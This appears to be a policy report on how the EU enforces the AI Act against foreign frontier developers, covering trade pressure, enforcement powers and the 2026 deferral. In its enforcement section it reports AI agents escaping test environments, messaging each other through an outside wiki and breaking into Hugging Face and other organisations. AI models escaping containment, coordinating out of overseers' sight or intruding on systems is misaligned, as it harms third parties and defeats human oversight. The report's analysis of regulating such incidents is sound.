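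In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for their traffic. The statement does not commit the EU to changing the AI Act. It also records the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which would give Washington another supply it could interrupt.

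South Korea's commitment is broader. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea and the United States promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including rules for online platforms. American negotiators could argue that a duty to test AI models before release is an unnecessary barrier. South Korea could reply that testing is necessary, but it would be defending a safety law in a negotiation that also covers its car exports.

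The American claim that EU digital rules discriminate against US companies rests mostly on which companies are regulated and fined. The Commission has named seven companies as gatekeepers under the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Five of them are American, and American companies have received the largest fines. The Commission replies that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU. The other two gatekeepers are China's ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking.

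If a law counted as discriminatory whenever its burden fell only on foreign companies, most countries could not regulate frontier AI, because they have no frontier developers of their own. A fairer test is whether the law would treat a domestic company with the same model the same way. The AI Act passes this test because its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to Mistral as well as to OpenAI, whereas a preference for European suppliers in public contracts would fail it. But the US Trade Representative decides what counts as discrimination under Section 301, and the EU cannot overrule it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, though the timing alone doesn't show that American threats were the cause.

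### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that loses access to a closed model can turn to an open-weight model it has already downloaded, which no export order can switch off. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

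Switching to an open model three months behind the best released models would hardly matter to a ministry that uses AI to draft letters or write ordinary software. Having that fallback strengthens the ministry's position in a dispute with the developer. A six-month lag is more serious for people defending a power grid, since an attacker with a newer model could exploit weaknesses that the defenders' model cannot find. If METR's estimate that internal models are two months ahead of released ones still holds, the best open model is about five months behind what the leading developers have.

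These lags also limit what Washington can achieve by withholding a model. If open models take six or seven months to catch up in hacking, an export order can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. Allies would lose time they could have used to repair their systems, and afterwards anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

If such a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, its weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and holding them in memory takes at least six processors with 192 gigabytes each. A small country can afford that for its cybersecurity agency. Serving all of its hospitals and offices would take many more processors, most of them from American designers whose exports the US government already controls.

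The other dependence is on China. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five senators warned the administration that sudden restrictions would push companies and governments towards Chinese models and expose them to risks of censorship and espionage. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They also wrote that OpenAI's models had broken into a company's network during a test, and that the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. The senators had reason to stress the danger because they were arguing for clearer American rules, but the company's experience shows that a Chinese model can be more useful even when American models are available.

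A state can reduce some of these risks by running the model on its own computers, disconnected from the developer, which then receives no data. Political bias in the answers would remain, and the model might still contain a hidden instruction to behave differently in certain situations, which testers could easily miss. The state would also depend on Moonshot and its competitors to keep publishing weights. If they stopped, whether by choice or on Beijing's orders, the copies already downloaded would fall further behind every month.

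Mistral's Large 4 is behind the leading American models, but it gives European governments an alternative from a company under EU law. A government could keep both a European and a Chinese model ready and use the weaker one where trust matters more than ability.

Open weights solve the access problem that kept ENISA waiting until September. Any regulator with the hardware can test a published model for as long as it likes, using its own prompts, without asking the developer or the US government. But unless the developer agrees to earlier testing, the regulator will learn of a dangerous ability only after copies of the model have spread.

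## What has the EU required of foreign frontier developers, and has it enforced it?

The EU imposes more legal duties on foreign AI developers than any other jurisdiction without a frontier developer of its own. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. By early December, the Commission had sent developers many questions but did not appear to have fined any of them, ordered a change to a model or taken a model off the market.

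### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the provider of a GPAI model four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation and hand it over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
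- Publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template.

The copyright duty affects training more than the others do. EU law lets publishers reserve their rights against data mining, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website, and a provider's copyright policy must cover how the provider detects and respects such notices. A recital extends this duty to training anywhere in the world. A Californian company would have to respect a French newspaper's notice even if it copied the articles onto servers in Oregon. The company could argue that American law governs copying in Oregon and that a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

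A newspaper can use the public summary to check whether a developer scraped its site. The template calls for large developers to list their main datasets and the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list can complain or sue without the Commission's help.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative, who works under a written mandate, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the Office, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe but little to seize, because it may be a law firm that holds none of the developer's money and only the records the developer has sent it. The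 Act's fines for GPAI models apply only to providers.

### Duties for the most capable models

A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk, but the Commission decides. For models that do count, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect against attacks on the model and the computers that hold it.

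The evaluation must reflect the "state of the art", but the article doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make or what level of risk is too high. The Commission relies on the Code of Practice for such details.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of GPAI models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code turns some of the Act's general duties into specific ones. A signatory must make its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also let independent outsiders test the model, unless it cannot find qualified testers or can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

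A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rules on copyright. It must still meet the Act's requirements for documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary.

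Christoph points out that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. This is a modest incentive to sign, since a company with a large legal department may prefer answering extra requests to making a promise about how it will develop its next model.

No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Chinese companies may also have fewer obligations under the EU's AI Act than their American competitors. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model below the threshold qualifies for the Act's exemptions for open models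 if its developer releases it under an open licence and the Commission does not designate it as a systemic risk. Newer Chinese models may be above the threshold.

A dispute over privacy shows how a Chinese developer might respond to a request under the AI Act. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its model weights remained available for download.

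### What the Commission's powers require from a company abroad

The AI Act gives the Commission four powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The powers are designed to escalate, but the Commission doesn't have to use them all in order.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What it depends on if the company is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Complete and honest replies |
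| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Test it, or appoint experts to do so | The company opening its systems, and its government allowing it |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company changing the model or closing European accounts |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | Impose up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Money or property within reach of European courts |

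Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It cannot search an office in San Francisco to check that the answers are complete. It reserves the right to interview company staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), but an engineer in California could decline. The AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel may be more useful, since employees can use it to send documents that the company left out.

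The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act when the information it has received is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, which the developer could otherwise use to train its next model to pass the tests.

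A company can provide most of this access over the internet, so its willingness to cooperate matters more than where its servers are. Its own government could forbid that access, as the United States did in June for all foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a developer obeying its government's ban could argue that its refusal was neither. The Commission could still try to keep the untested model off the European market.

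Article 93 lets the Commission require developers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Under a separate clause, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition. The Commission could therefore, in principle, order a model off the market without evaluating it, though a court would probably ask whether such a severe step was proportionate.

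Before opening proceedings that might lead to a fine, the Commission can temporarily ban a company from offering a model if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or another public interest. It must base the ban on a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. To carry out the ban, it would need the company to block European users. If the company refused, the Commission would probably have to ask national authorities and courts to act against the European firms that resell the model.

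Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, giving a misleading answer and refusing access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover for refusing information or access, but the article does not. The 3 percent maximum applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million, though the fine must be proportionate.

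Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American courts generally don't enforce other governments' fines, but the EU should still be able to collect from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have subsidiaries in Ireland and many paying customers in Europe.

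### Enforcement from August to November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception, so a provider that doesn't reply could be fined.

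Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received a request. Commission spokesman Regnier said that one set of questions concerned safety and security and another concerned copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

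In a speech to the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said their subjects included security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Companies build such environments for training and testing, so the Commission is already using a law about sales to ask about development.

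It had good reason to ask, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests.

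In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Using someone else's wiki may not count as a serious incident under the Act, which defines the term to cover harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI may have preferred to report it rather than argue about the definition. Filing a report exposes a company to little legal risk, because the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

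Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the matter for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. If the matter was a serious incident, whether OpenAI reported it without undue delay could depend on when the report arrived. On 11 September Regnier told the companies to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

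At that point the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, the AI Office sent them requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

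In November a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

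Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. It began applying the Digital Services Act to the largest online platforms in August 2023. Christoph notes that it opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. But developers replace frontier models much faster than platforms change their basic design. If an AI case took as long, the fine would concern a model that hardly anyone still used, and would mainly serve as a warning about later models.

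### Does the Act apply when an agent escapes from a test?

Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission says that companies must follow the Act and that it will take all necessary steps to make sure they do.

The developers' best argument begins with the definition of a GPAI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 55 does not apply to a model outside that definition, so the developer had no duty under that article to contain it. The legislators also put an exclusion for testing in the article on the Act's scope, which was almost certainly deliberate. A company should be able to tell from the text of a law whether it faces a fine of 3 percent of its turnover. If Europeans now think tests are dangerous enough to regulate, they can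 amend the Act.

The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development. That duty would mean very little if everything before the model went on the market were exempt. The exclusion and the duty are compatible if a model is exempt only while it remains experimental, and the company must account for the risks it took during development once it puts the model on the market.

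The Commission can also draw on its guidelines, which treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI tested an unreleased version from the same run as a version already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market and that the exclusion had ended. This reading fits how companies work, since they often release several versions from one run.

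A weaker argument is that the agents reached the real internet, and the Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face.

The answer may therefore differ between incidents. If the agents ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe, the developer can't easily claim that it was testing before release. If the developer never sold the model or anything else from the same training run, its argument is strong. In September, the Commission declined to comment on which of the models involved were available in the EU.

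The dispute matters more for fines than for requests for information. Even if the break-ins themselves fall outside the Act, they are evidence of how well a company secures its models and assesses their risks, so the Commission can ask about them to judge the models now on sale. A company that refused to answer would risk a fine for refusing. If the Commission fined a developer for the break-in itself, the Court of Justice would have to decide what the exclusion covers. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

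### Staff, money and technical means

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff. In a report cited by Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

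Eighty people is a fair number to supervise 30 or so companies, but testing a frontier model takes more time and skill than reading a company's answers to a request, and the Office has to supervise some AI systems as well as models.

The Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Most of its members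 work in universities, so they can advise the Office but cannot replace a full-time testing team.

Before hiring an outside tester, the Commission must check whether the expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from bias, but the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often got it by working for the developers. Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

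With so few testers, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it about their training compute and test results. In an open letter to the European Council in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They ask the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI.

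The Office could check test results without repeating every test. If a developer reported 200 tests and misreported ten of them, rerunning 20 at random would give the Office about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one false result. A developer that knew this might be more careful with all 200. Random checks would not reveal a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for, so the Office would also need to design some of its own tests.

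The best evidence of how much compute a developer used for training is in its machine logs and its bills from data centres, most of which are in the United States. The Commission can demand copies from the developer, but it would need help from the data-centre operators or the American government to confirm that the copies were complete.

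## What did the EU defer and simplify, and did that weaken its hold on developers?

On 27 July 2026, the EU postponed most of its duties for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Many of those duties would have begun on 2 August, the day the Commission gained its power to fine frontier developers. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law firm Cooley dates the final adoption to 29 June.

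### Which dates moved

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| At least one national test environment in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
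| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same marks, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The same duties, for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties for models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

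The omnibus kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities' existing high-risk systems but widened which systems count as existing. A system now qualifies if it was on the market before the new start date for high-risk duties, rather than the old one. A city that buys a benefits-screening tool first sold in early 2027 therefore has until 2030 to comply, whereas under the original Act the duties would have applied from the first day. Some summaries get the deadline wrong. Cooley lists it as a deferral from 2026 to 2030, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording side by side, and both give 2030.

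The omnibus also made some duties permanently lighter. AI in machinery will fall under the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028. Companies must help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge. Some companies with up to 749 employees get simpler paperwork previously reserved for smaller ones. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, reports that the EU institutions describe these changes as simplification without deregulation.

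None of those changes was aimed at frontier models, but another, less noticed change does affect them. The Commission can no longer give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under an existing law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission probably lost little in practice, because it still decides whether the Code is adequate and kept a separate power to write common rules for model developers if a code falls short.

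### What the EU tightened

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and it applies to systems already on the market.

A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It can also break the ban with a general image generator if two things are true:

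- The system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

The law's examples of safeguards include filtering prompts and images, cleaning the training data and training the system to refuse, so the ban can affect training as well as sales. Developers can choose other safeguards that work well enough. An open-weight developer also has a defence if users can produce the material only after substantial retraining, and it could argue that publishing weights alone supplies a model rather than a system.

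The ban was Parliament's idea and was not in the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Lawmakers had in mind the investigation of X that the Commission had opened in January 2026, under the EU's rules for large platforms, over sexualised images made with Grok. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer in the earlier example, with $68 billion in revenue, 7 percent would be $4.76 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on models.

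The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities still supervise some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, courts and banking. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

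The Office has powers over these systems that it lacks over models. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, seal them if necessary, and ask national police for help if the company obstructs it. It can order a company to keep documents, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. The example developer would pay up to $9.3 million a day.

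A drawback of central supervision is that developers no longer risk early action by the most determined of 27 countries, although they now face one supervisor with strong powers. Italy's data-protection authority forced changes to ChatGPT in 2023 without waiting for anyone in Brussels. Under the AI Act, a national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules for systems must ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Under the same law, the Office should have adequate resources, but the law provides no money for them.

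### What the deferral changes for a model maker

The postponed duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and a frontier developer owes them only when it sells such a system itself, for example a recruitment tool under its own name. The EU has not postponed the developer's duties to test, document and secure the model, so the delay has little direct effect on the EU's hold on frontier development.

Postponement weakens the EU's hold on developers indirectly, through contracts. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The omnibus strengthened this rule by naming suppliers of AI models and making breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Mishcon's *Article 25* reproduces the older text, which doesn't name model suppliers, and the AI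 Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current one. But Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so nobody has to sign such an agreement before December 2027.

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for models, but national authorities enforce most of its rules for high-risk systems. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, but the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop models, so a Spanish or Irish authority could apparently fine an American developer that denied a local software firm the information it needed. The deferral delayed the first such case by at least 16 months.

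Until then, software firms must rely on Article 53, which already requires the developer to explain its model well enough for them to meet their own duties under the Act. As long as a maker of hiring software has few such duties, it has less reason to ask for an explanation, and the developer can argue that a shorter one is enough.

Article 25 may help those firms less than they hope, even when it applies. It specifies little about what suppliers owe one another. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier should have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific duty. Software firms often buy a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Others sell agents that combine several models and use outside services such as search engines, so they may not know who all their suppliers are. Schnurr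 proposes that each company ask its direct supplier, which would then ask the next one up the chain.

Schnurr also thinks a supplier should be able to avoid the duty by clearly forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knowingly accepts such a use. A developer could then give up European customers in hiring and credit scoring and keep all the others, so it would lose much less business than by leaving the EU. The paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Suppliers like Microsoft would benefit from narrow duties, though the practical difficulties Schnurr describes are real.

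Article 111 further weakens the demand for information by exempting high-risk systems that are on the market before the start date, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. The original Act had the same exemption, but the German law firm SRD notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the cut-off moved with the new dates. The omnibus also confirmed that once a company has lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off, it can keep selling others of the same type and model under the exemption.

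The delay will have effects for years. If companies launch hiring tools at a steady rate and replace or redesign each one after four years, the high-risk duties will cover 25 percent of the tools in use by December 2028, compared with 58 percent under the original dates.

What counts as a significant change is uncertain, particularly when a firm replaces the model inside its tool. A recital in the original Act treats the term as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements. A new model could easily do that. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, so a firm that uses a closed model may lose its exemption because its supplier forces it to switch. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can leave the design unchanged for as long as it likes. The exemption therefore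 most benefits firms that use open-weight models, including Chinese models whose developers the EU would struggle to reach.

### A hiring tool sold on three dates

A software firm in Dublin builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to private employers. The tool uses a closed model that an American developer released in 2026. The legal duties depend on when the firm first sells the tool.

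| Duty | June 2026 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer explains the model to the firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer and firm agree in writing on information, access and help | Only after a redesign | Only after a redesign | Yes |
| Firm tells applicants when they are dealing with a chatbot | From August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm marks any text the tool generates, subject to the Act's exceptions | By 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
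| Firm manages risks, checks its data, keeps technical records, assesses whether the tool complies and registers it | Only after a redesign | Only after a redesign | Yes |
| Employer assigns a competent person to oversee the tool, keeps its logs and tells applicants about it | Only after a redesign | Only after a redesign | Yes |
| Firm and employer obey data-protection and discrimination law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

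"Redesign" here means a significant change to the design on or after 2 December 2027.

The June 2026 tool would have been exempt from the high-risk duties under the original Act too, but the omnibus gives its maker more time to change it without losing the exemption. If the firm rebuilt the tool around a new model in March 2027, it would keep the exemption, whereas the original Act would probably have imposed all the high-risk duties.

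The omnibus helps the maker of the November 2027 tool most, because under the old dates it would have owed every duty in the table from the first sale. For the January 2028 tool, the omnibus changes almost nothing apart from strengthening the wording of Article 25. So the firm has a good reason to sell one copy in November rather than wait for January. This works only if the tool is nearly finished, because a major improvement after 2 December would end the exemption.

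Employers may still demand what the law does not yet require. A large bank that will use the tool for years could ask for the risk assessment and test results now, and write into the contract that the firm must meet the high-risk rules by December 2027. A smaller employer is unlikely to have that bargaining power.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

The official explanation is that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a vague legal duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests and procedures, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish theirs by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also cite late guidance and member states' delay in setting up authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise names standards as a cause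 of the extension.

The standards were late, which was the stated reason for the delay, and companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. But the Commission could have written common specifications itself, which the Act allows when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the necessary support was ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at those latest dates, so companies can wait until then even if the standards arrive early.

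Worry about competitiveness explains more of the law, including the permanent reductions, which late standards would not justify. The Commission was open about this motive. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected its whole digital package, which also covers data protection, to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That is less than 0.03 percent of the EU's yearly output, so the political signal may have mattered more than the savings. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

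In a July 2025 letter, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and models. Commission spokesman Regnier replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems but not those for models. The letter alone doesn't show why the Commission changed its position.

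Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament and the Council missed an expected deal in late April 2026 because they disagreed about AI in products already covered by EU safety law. That dispute mattered a great deal to European manufacturers of machines and medical devices but little to OpenAI.

American pressure is the hardest explanation to test. The United States objected to European digital rules throughout 2025, and that November the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration and large technology companies were pressing the Commission over the AI Act. The US Trade Representative threatened fees on European services a month after the Commission made its proposal, so that threat could have affected only the later negotiations. The content of the law fits this explanation poorly, because an EU that mainly wanted to satisfy Washington would probably not have kept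 the duties that fall most heavily on American frontier developers or given the AI Office stronger powers over their products.

Late standards made some delay hard to avoid. Lobbying by European companies and concern about competitiveness best explain the delay's length and the lighter duties that came with it. American pressure may have helped, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

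### Liability and data protection

People harmed by an AI system can also sue its developer, and in September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them. National law usually requires claimants to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault led to the system's output.

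In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. The EU gave up a possible source of information about foreign developers that would not have depended on the AI Office's staff or priorities. The immediate loss is limited because parts of the directive relied on the AI Act's high-risk duties and would have had little effect before those duties began.

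A revised Product Liability Directive fills some of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts can order disclosure, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant may be able to sue its importer or representative there. But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so an applicant whom the hiring tool unfairly rejected would normally have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law.

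The EU is also revising its data-protection law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second omnibus that would, among other things, make it easier to train AI on personal data. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make AI training simpler (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Critics call the training clause a blanket permission (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

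Parliament was much further from agreement. In October, Ströbele Romero described its camps as far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks stopped for a time because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The changes had not become law by early December.

If they do, they could weaken the EU's hold on foreign developers more than the deferral has. The disputes that delayed Google's Bard and Meta AI, and took ChatGPT offline in Italy, all rested on data-protection law. If a clause expressly accepted training as a legitimate interest, regulators would find it harder to sustain an objection like Ireland's to Meta's training. They could still insist on clear information and a right to object, which is much of what they obtained from Google and OpenAI. Courts had begun to accept training on personal data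 before any reform. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from using public posts.

Workers might also lose a source of evidence. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. A rejected job applicant could use the same kind of request to find out what a hiring tool had recorded, without help from the AI Office.

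### How the delay looks to companies and other legislatures

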